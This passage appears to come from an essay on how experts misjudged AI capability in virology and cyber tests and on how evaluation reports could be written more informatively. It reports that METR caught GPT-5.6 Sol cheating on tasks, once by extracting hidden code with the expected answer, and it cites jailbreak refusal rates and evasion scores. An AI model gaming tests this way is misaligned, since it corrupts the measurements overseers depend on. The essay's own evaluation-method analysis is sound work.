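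SecureBio then gave virologists questions from the areas they considered themselves best at, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions they answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already done better than the median virologist.

The experts' average score was low partly because of how SecureBio decided which answers were right. A few virologists agreed on each correct answer, but a single virologist often disagrees with it. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains the views of many experts. Choosing the answer that several experts would accept is useful in a laboratory, but it does not require hands-on skill. The test also leaves out some especially hazardous material, and SecureBio stresses that a high score does not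 by itself measure danger.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that o3 had done it by April 2025, months after the survey.

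The two risk estimates also imply that the specialists thought early success unlikely. If q is the chance they gave to AI matching the team by early 2026, the date in the question, then their overall estimate should be an average of the risk with and without that success:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × risk without it

Even if the risk without it were zero, q could be at most 20%. If that risk were 0.2%, q would be about 8%. These figures are rough, because medians from different people need not fit together exactly.

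Taken literally, the specialists' answers meant that the risk was five times as high once o3 had matched the team. But when the institute later asked another 77 forecasters a very similar question, the median was still 0.3%. Some of them may not have known about o3's result, and others may have thought it less important than the first group had expected. Someone who imagines AI matching top virologists in the 2030s may also imagine it being much better by then at helping people with practical work. If AI matches them on the test years earlier, it may not yet have improved that much at practical help.

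The specialists also thought that more capable AI need not lead to a higher risk. They estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards that are hard to bypass and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

### AI help for beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how useful AI is for practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without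 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily have been due to chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

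While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 forecasters to predict the result. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts of how many beginners would complete the three central tasks:

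| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster overestimated both the beginners and AI. Superforecasters' medians were closest to the results, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists, but the groups were too small to establish this ranking firmly.

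The virologists' largest error was overestimating how often beginners would succeed without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the true figure. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while superforecasters expected it to double. When Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by about 40%, with a plausible range from a 26% reduction to a 162% increase. The virologists may therefore have predicted AI's relative effect more accurately than the superforecasters did.

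The trial also tests some forecasts better than others. Four successes out of 77 are enough to reject a true success rate of 27%. But so few people finished in either group that AI could still have more than doubled the rate, as the median forecaster expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

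After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters estimated the risk of an epidemic again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest reaction to a disappointing result was probably reasonable. An organizer of the trial, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that such trials measure participants' skill at using AI as well as what the models can do. Many participants may have been slow to learn, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it.

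AI has helped beginners far more with work on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study that used tasks relevant to biosecurity that required analysis but no laboratory work. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on these tasks than those with only the internet.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

At first, many readers attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

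Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice was also to blame. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notes for one task, which required choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

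This raises the apparent success rate of the practical part from 21% (12 out of 56) to as much as 41% (12 out of 29). The beginners were better at hands-on work than the trial had suggested, and the models were worse at a part of the work that needs only analysis.

These mistakes reduced the danger because they affected a necessary step and the beginners could not recognize them. They were also far less vivid than a wrong count of the r's in "strawberry", since only someone with training would notice that a model had chosen the wrong piece of DNA. This protection may already have weakened, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find that AI helps more. The forecasters, after seeing the result, expected only a small change. Their median prediction for the AI group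 was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### Forecasts of general progress

Forecasts of AI's general progress have more often been too low. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts estimated 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. Parry and colleagues also note that AI's scores on standard tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term.

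The superforecasters gave lower numbers than the experts for both the Olympiad and the laboratory trial, which made them less accurate about the Olympiad and more accurate about the trial. They may have understood the trial better, or they may just expect less change than experts do, which makes forecasts more accurate when AI falls short of expectations but less accurate when it advances quickly. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

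The questions also differed because success at the Olympiad depended on the model alone, while success in the laboratory depended on beginners asking good questions, recognizing bad answers and keeping their cells alive. A forecaster could therefore underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate what people will achieve with it.

### Why the experts were wrong

Experts underestimated AI on the virology test and at the Olympiad, but overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. If vivid AI mistakes generally led experts to underestimate AI, the experts' errors should mostly have been underestimates. Vivid mistakes could still have influenced some experts, but other explanations fit the results at least as well.

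For the virology test, the simplest explanation is that the experts had not seen the relevant results. Gemini 1.5 Pro could outperform the median virologist from February 2024, but SecureBio discovered this only about a year later. People asked in the meantime could not have looked it up, and few would have learned it from experience. SecureBio asked some of the virologists in its project whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. Almost all thought that a model as good as they were would make them much more productive. Some may have given up on AI after seeing an early model fail, but nobody seems to have asked them whether this had happened.

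Some forecasters of the laboratory trial may have known about AI's test scores and relied on them too much. A person who beats 94% of virologists at troubleshooting could probably guide a beginner through an experiment, and the forecasters may have assumed that a model with the same score could too. This would be human projection after an impressive success, the reverse of dismissing AI after a silly mistake. The trial's organizer wrote that the result pointed to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores alone. But projection cannot explain why virologists expected so many beginners to succeed without AI. They had probably forgotten how hard the work was before they learned it.

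Financial and professional interests explain more about the argument over the espionage report, where Anthropic and Meta both had something to gain, than about the forecasts. A virologist who wanted to protect the profession's status probably wouldn't have predicted that 30% of beginners could do the work in eight weeks.

Caution about extraordinary claims also played a part. Anthropic said that something had happened for the first time, published little evidence and stood to benefit if people believed it. A careful reader should have wanted more proof even if Claude had never invented a password. Kostas T, djnn and Kirk could have made the same complaints about a report in which the AI worked perfectly. Similar caution may have kept the Olympiad forecasts low. Expecting little change is often a good rule, but it has worked badly for AI.

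Mitrokotsa's argument and the story about the invented flaw in 2024 are the clearest signs that mistakes influenced experts' conclusions. Mitrokotsa reasonably used the mistakes to question how autonomous the attack had been, but she still warned that AI could change the threat faster than defences could adapt.

The people in the laboratory trial had more direct experience of AI's failures. Between the second and eighth weeks, those using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The users had often received wrong advice and were no more likely to finish than those without AI, so their loss of confidence was at least partly justified. But they were using models from mid-2025, and someone who remembers only the disappointment may be just as doubtful of newer models that no longer make the same mistakes.

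## How evaluation results could be reported

Experts made some of their wrong judgments because they lacked information. For about a year nobody knew that a Google model could outperform the median virologist at troubleshooting, and critics of Anthropic's espionage report could not check its main figure. Most people know even less, since they often see a funny screenshot before any test result. Clearer reports could at least give them evidence to weigh against the screenshot.

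### What readers get now

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, also called a model report, along with shorter posts for a wider audience. One such post, OpenAI's *path to astra*, reports the company's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) for cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This figure measures only the safeguards, so it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past them. It may also make the safeguards seem stronger than they are. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. In reality, some jailbreaks probably work most of the time and others never do. An attacker will look for one that works, so the success rate of the best jailbreak would be more useful than the average. However,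 OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which could make repeated attempts harder.

AISI's report on the simulated network Zero Energy describes what the Astra models could do with the safeguards off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 of the 12 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Without that detail, a reader might reasonably have wondered which of the network's defences had worked.

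AISI also reports what its simulated networks leave out. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the attacks start once the attacker first gains access to the network, so they don't test how an attacker would get in. The networks it describes also had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy later added some automated protection.

An evaluator may also have no trustworthy number to report. METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, but caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR said the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted such cheating.

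Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 25. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 71% if the testers drop the 15 tasks where it cheated. The lowest figure is the fairest measure of honest work. But finding a way to cheat can take considerable skill, so readers interested in hacking ability should see the 15 separately. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary, which readers need to know to judge how independent the summary is.

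News reports often emphasize the most striking number. Like Constantin's headline, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) opened with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in. But its first paragraph also mentioned the disabled safeguards, the lack of a security team and the setup error. A few sentences were enough to prevent the worst misreadings, though the typical time and cost would also have been useful.

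### The STREAM standard

The most detailed proposal for improving model reports is STREAM, which covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. Many of them would help with the mistakes in reasoning that vivid failures encourage:

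| What STREAM asks for | Misreading it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| The threat model that the test is relevant to | Taking any failure as reassurance |
| The score that would rule a capability out, and whether testers chose it in advance | Accepting an explanation that testers invented after seeing the score |
| Which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
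| The prompts, tools and computing limits | Mistaking weak elicitation for a weak model |
| Suitable summary scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty | Mistaking one lucky or unlucky run for normal performance |
| Human scores on the same test | Not knowing whether 50% is good or bad |

STREAM measures only how clearly developers report a test. The report of a badly designed test can meet every criterion, and a high grade does not mean the model is safe. The first version also applies only to tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, so it does not fully cover trials such as the one with beginners in a laboratory.

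*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade the reports for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which all date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that can apply to one test. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the o3 report 11 of 20. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

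Some of the gaps could mislead even a careful reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling, so the equal scores could hide progress in troubleshooting experiments.

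The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison overstates how well the model did relative to them. Even so, readers would judge the danger very differently if they were told that the model was about as good as an expert rather than better than the last Gemini.

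Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so most others were probably worse. Developers may have improved since then.

### Typical results next to the best ones

People who have seen only a model's vivid mistakes are likely to underestimate its best performance, and people who have read only headlines about record scores may overestimate its typical performance. A report can correct both errors by giving the model's average and maximum scores. McCaslin and colleagues expect these to be the most informative scores in most cases. The average describes normal behaviour, while the maximum may show what the model could do more often with better tools.

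Their invented example of a good report shows how much one model's scores can vary. The imaginary model averages 47.3% on a test and reaches 68.8% in its best run. With better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts, its average rises to 63.7%.

A model's best score is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because it tends to rise with more runs. Suppose a model averages 47%, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Its best score will be around 59% in 10 runs and 67% in 100. A company can therefore make its model look powerful by running the test many times, or harmless by stopping early.

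### Attempts and cost

A single success rate can also hide how likely a model is to succeed over repeated attempts. Reports could give the chance of at least one success in 1, 5 and 20 attempts, for example, along with the chance that every attempt succeeds. This would help readers who see 10% as a failing grade, when an attacker may be able to try 20 times.

The attempts should use different wordings of the prompt. Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance that all five succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Repeating a single prompt will therefore tend to make a model look less capable and more reliable than users will find it.

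Reports could also give the cost per success, which is the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds 4% of the time at $20 an attempt costs $500 per success. One that always succeeds at $168 an attempt costs $168 per success, even though each attempt costs more than eight times as much.

### When every attempt fails

Readers can easily take "0 successes in 20 attempts" to mean that a model cannot do the task. The result only puts an upper limit on how often it would succeed. If the true success rate is p, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^20. At a rate of 14%, that chance is about 5%:

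(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is no more than about 14%, because at any higher rate the chance of 20 failures in a row would be below 5%. For a larger number of attempts, dividing 3 by that number gives a close approximation of the upper limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
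|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies when a model succeeds in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

Even 300 failures in 300 attempts would not rule out rare success, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would still be about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit applies only to the conditions that testers used, and only if their attempts were independent. A report should therefore give the limit together with how testers elicited the model's behavior, and avoid the word "cannot" unless other evidence supports it.

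### Results for each skill

One overall score encourages people to think of ability as a single quantity, which is the assumption behind much of human projection. Irregular's results for separate cyber skills show what such a score would hide:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
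| Simple average | 77% | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra had reached the top score on two kinds of task and had hardly improved at evasion, but the average gives the impression of moderate improvement across the board. A company with good monitoring would learn much more from the separate figures for each kind of task. These figures also show the limits of tests made up of short tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's network attacks but never got into Zero Energy.

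Morris and colleagues propose showing evaluation results as a jaggedness profile, a chart of how far a model is above or below people on each skill. This would keep the detail that their single index of unevenness loses. They discuss several ways to choose the skills. Established lists of broad cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, contain only 10 to 20 categories, which could fit into a model report. Practical skills, such as coding, are easier for users to understand, but a European list of professional skills has about 14,000. Policymakers might prefer a profile based on what people use AI for, although that changes quickly.

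Practical skills seem the best categories to report when judging danger. A low score for evading detection is directly relevant to a cyberattack, but readers would have to guess how a low score for "reasoning" affects one. Testers should also compare models with experts, since a model that hacks better than the average adult may still be harmless. Too few categories could hide a dangerous strength, so testers would need to start from the threat model and identify the skills it requires.

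### Why the model failed

A list of failures is much more useful when it gives their causes. A model may fail a task because it refuses, loses access to a tool, runs out of time or lacks the necessary skill. Only the last kind of failure is good evidence that it lacks the capability, but a plain success rate doesn't distinguish between them. Reports could give the number of failures from each cause, which would also show whether a memorable mistake happened once or in half the attempts.

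Testers also have to check that the fault is not in the test. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe a system for testing models in business software and recommend examining the test before blaming the system under test. They work for EPAM, a company that builds such software, and their advice comes partly from defects in their own tests. An AI model they used as a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it judged them again. Test errors can also make a model look better than it is. When they checked 216 pieces of converted database code against a real database, they could show that only 108 were correct, fewer than the system had reported.

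For each common failure, a report should also say whether the harm depends on the step that failed. This would help keep readers from concluding that a model isn't dangerous just because it made a stupid mistake. STREAM partly covers this by asking developers to name the threat and explain why the test is a suitable measure of it. Developers could add a sentence such as "An attacker would need this step, and the model failed at it in 9 of 10 attempts" or "An attacker could skip this step". Testers will sometimes be wrong about this, but readers will be able to see the assumption and dispute it.

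### A paragraph rewritten

Suppose testers have finished evaluating an imaginary model called Heron, and their report begins like this:

> Heron still makes mistakes that no professional would make. In one attempt to break into a simulated company network, it mistook the name of the office printer for the administrator's password. It succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts. We consider its cyber risk low.

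Every fact in this paragraph could be true, but the printer makes the conclusion feel much better supported than it is. The testers could use the same evaluation to write this:

> The public version of Heron, with its safeguards on, took control of a simulated company network in 3 of 20 attempts (15%, with a plausible range of 3–38%). At that rate, five independent attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success. The 20 attempts cost $800, or about $267 per success. The fastest success took two hours and the median took five. Of the 17 failures, six were refusals and four came from a fault in our software. In the other seven, Heron found no way in five times and twice reported a password that did not exist, once giving the name of the office printer. Excluding the refusals and software faults, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker would need a real password, but could test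 a false one in seconds. Our network was unmonitored. On a monitored network, a failed login might raise an alarm, and Heron scored 35% in separate tests of evasion, compared with 75% for professional testers. On a second, better-protected network it failed in all 20 attempts, so its true success rate there could still be as high as 14%. These results do not rule out that Heron could seriously help an attacker whose target has weak monitoring.

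The new version still includes the printer mistake, but it also reports how often such mistakes happened and how much they would hinder an attacker. It adds the poor evasion results and the failures on the second network, which are better reasons for reassurance than the printer, so the revision does not simply make Heron look more dangerous.

The testers had to make some debatable choices. The rate of 3 in 10 is a better guide to what Heron could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. But it rests on very few attempts, and Heron may have refused in cases where it would have failed anyway, so the paragraph gives both rates. The testers should also have decided before the evaluation which failures they would set aside, because people are tempted to look for a software fault whenever a result is inconvenient.

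### Drawbacks of fuller reports

The most obvious danger of reporting a model's best results is that companies will use them as advertising. "Our model can break into company networks" is a safety warning, but it may also impress investors and customers. Reporting only the best results would replace one distortion with another, and readers might start to believe that every user can get them every time. It is harder to mislead readers when a report also gives the typical result, the number of runs, the cost and the conditions that helped the model. But a company's marketing department or a newspaper can still quote only the best result.

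Fuller reports may also go unread. The rewritten account of Heron is several times as long as the original, and a real model report may cover dozens of tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM mainly for specialists who check developers' claims, and they provide a three-page template to make compliance easier. The public needs something shorter, so a developer could begin the report with four or five sentences on the typical and best results, the main conditions and what the test cannot rule out, and put the rest in an appendix. Journalists tend to take their first paragraph from the top of a document, so this summary may have more influence than the rest of the report.

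Publishing details could help attackers as well, because a precise account of how testers got the best performance out of a model shows others how to do the same. In biology, even an example question might reveal something hazardous. STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Developers can also black out parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how hard it is.

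This seems a sensible compromise, but it requires readers to trust the independent body, which often depends on the developer for access. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about its research. Developers could reduce the problem by withholding less. The number of attempts, the success rate and the causes of failure rarely help an attacker much, and they are the most useful details for deciding how much weight to give a vivid mistake.

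### Whether presentation changes judgment

The case for these changes assumes that better numbers improve people's judgment. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, because patients often hear a memorable story about a treatment as well as statistics on how well it works. In 2005 Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel asked people to imagine that they had angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and to choose between two treatments after seeing the success rates and reading stories about individual patients. The stories had less influence when participants also saw the success rates as a pictograph, a diagram with one small symbol for each patient.

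A report on Heron could use the same idea, showing its 20 attempts as small squares coloured by result: success, refusal, software fault or real failure. Readers would see the printer mistake as one square among 20. But the participants in the medical study made a hypothetical choice between two treatments with known success rates. Judging the danger of an AI model is harder, because the success rate on a test is only one step towards the answer.

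Several meta-analyses have compared how well stories and statistics persuade people. In 1997, Allen and Preiss found a small average advantage for statistics, with a correlation of about 0.1 (roughly d = 0.2). This is about the same as the average preference for humans over AI in one of the reviews of algorithm aversion. In 2015, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. In 2020, Freling and colleagues concluded that stories are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally involved, for example because a threat is severe or concerns their own health.

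These findings are mildly encouraging for reports on funny mistakes, which affect beliefs but rarely arouse strong emotions. Statistics may do less against a frightening story, such as one about a chatbot that seems to threaten its user. However, the meta-analyses mostly compared story-based messages with statistical ones, rather than testing whether a statistic weakens a story people have already heard. A report would need to weaken the story for readers who have already seen a screenshot of the mistake.

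Research on AI offers only indirect support. Participants in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues saw a full record of results, which may be why failures on easy tasks did not put them off much more than failures on hard ones. The "black box" experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux showed that presentation can affect how people use an AI. Neither experiment compared ways of writing an evaluation report.

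No published experiment appears to have tested whether any reporting format improves readers' judgments of AI danger. To test the STREAM checklist, McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two model reports with a near-final version and checked whether their scores were similar. The study did not test what the reports led readers to believe.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a real evaluation, write it up in both of Heron's styles, and randomly assign people to read one version. They could then ask readers to predict known results left out of both versions, such as how often the model broke into another network or gave false passwords there. These predictions would be more informative than asking how dangerous the model seems, which would show only whether the format makes readers more or less worried. The better format is the one whose readers predict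 more accurately, though another format may be better than both.
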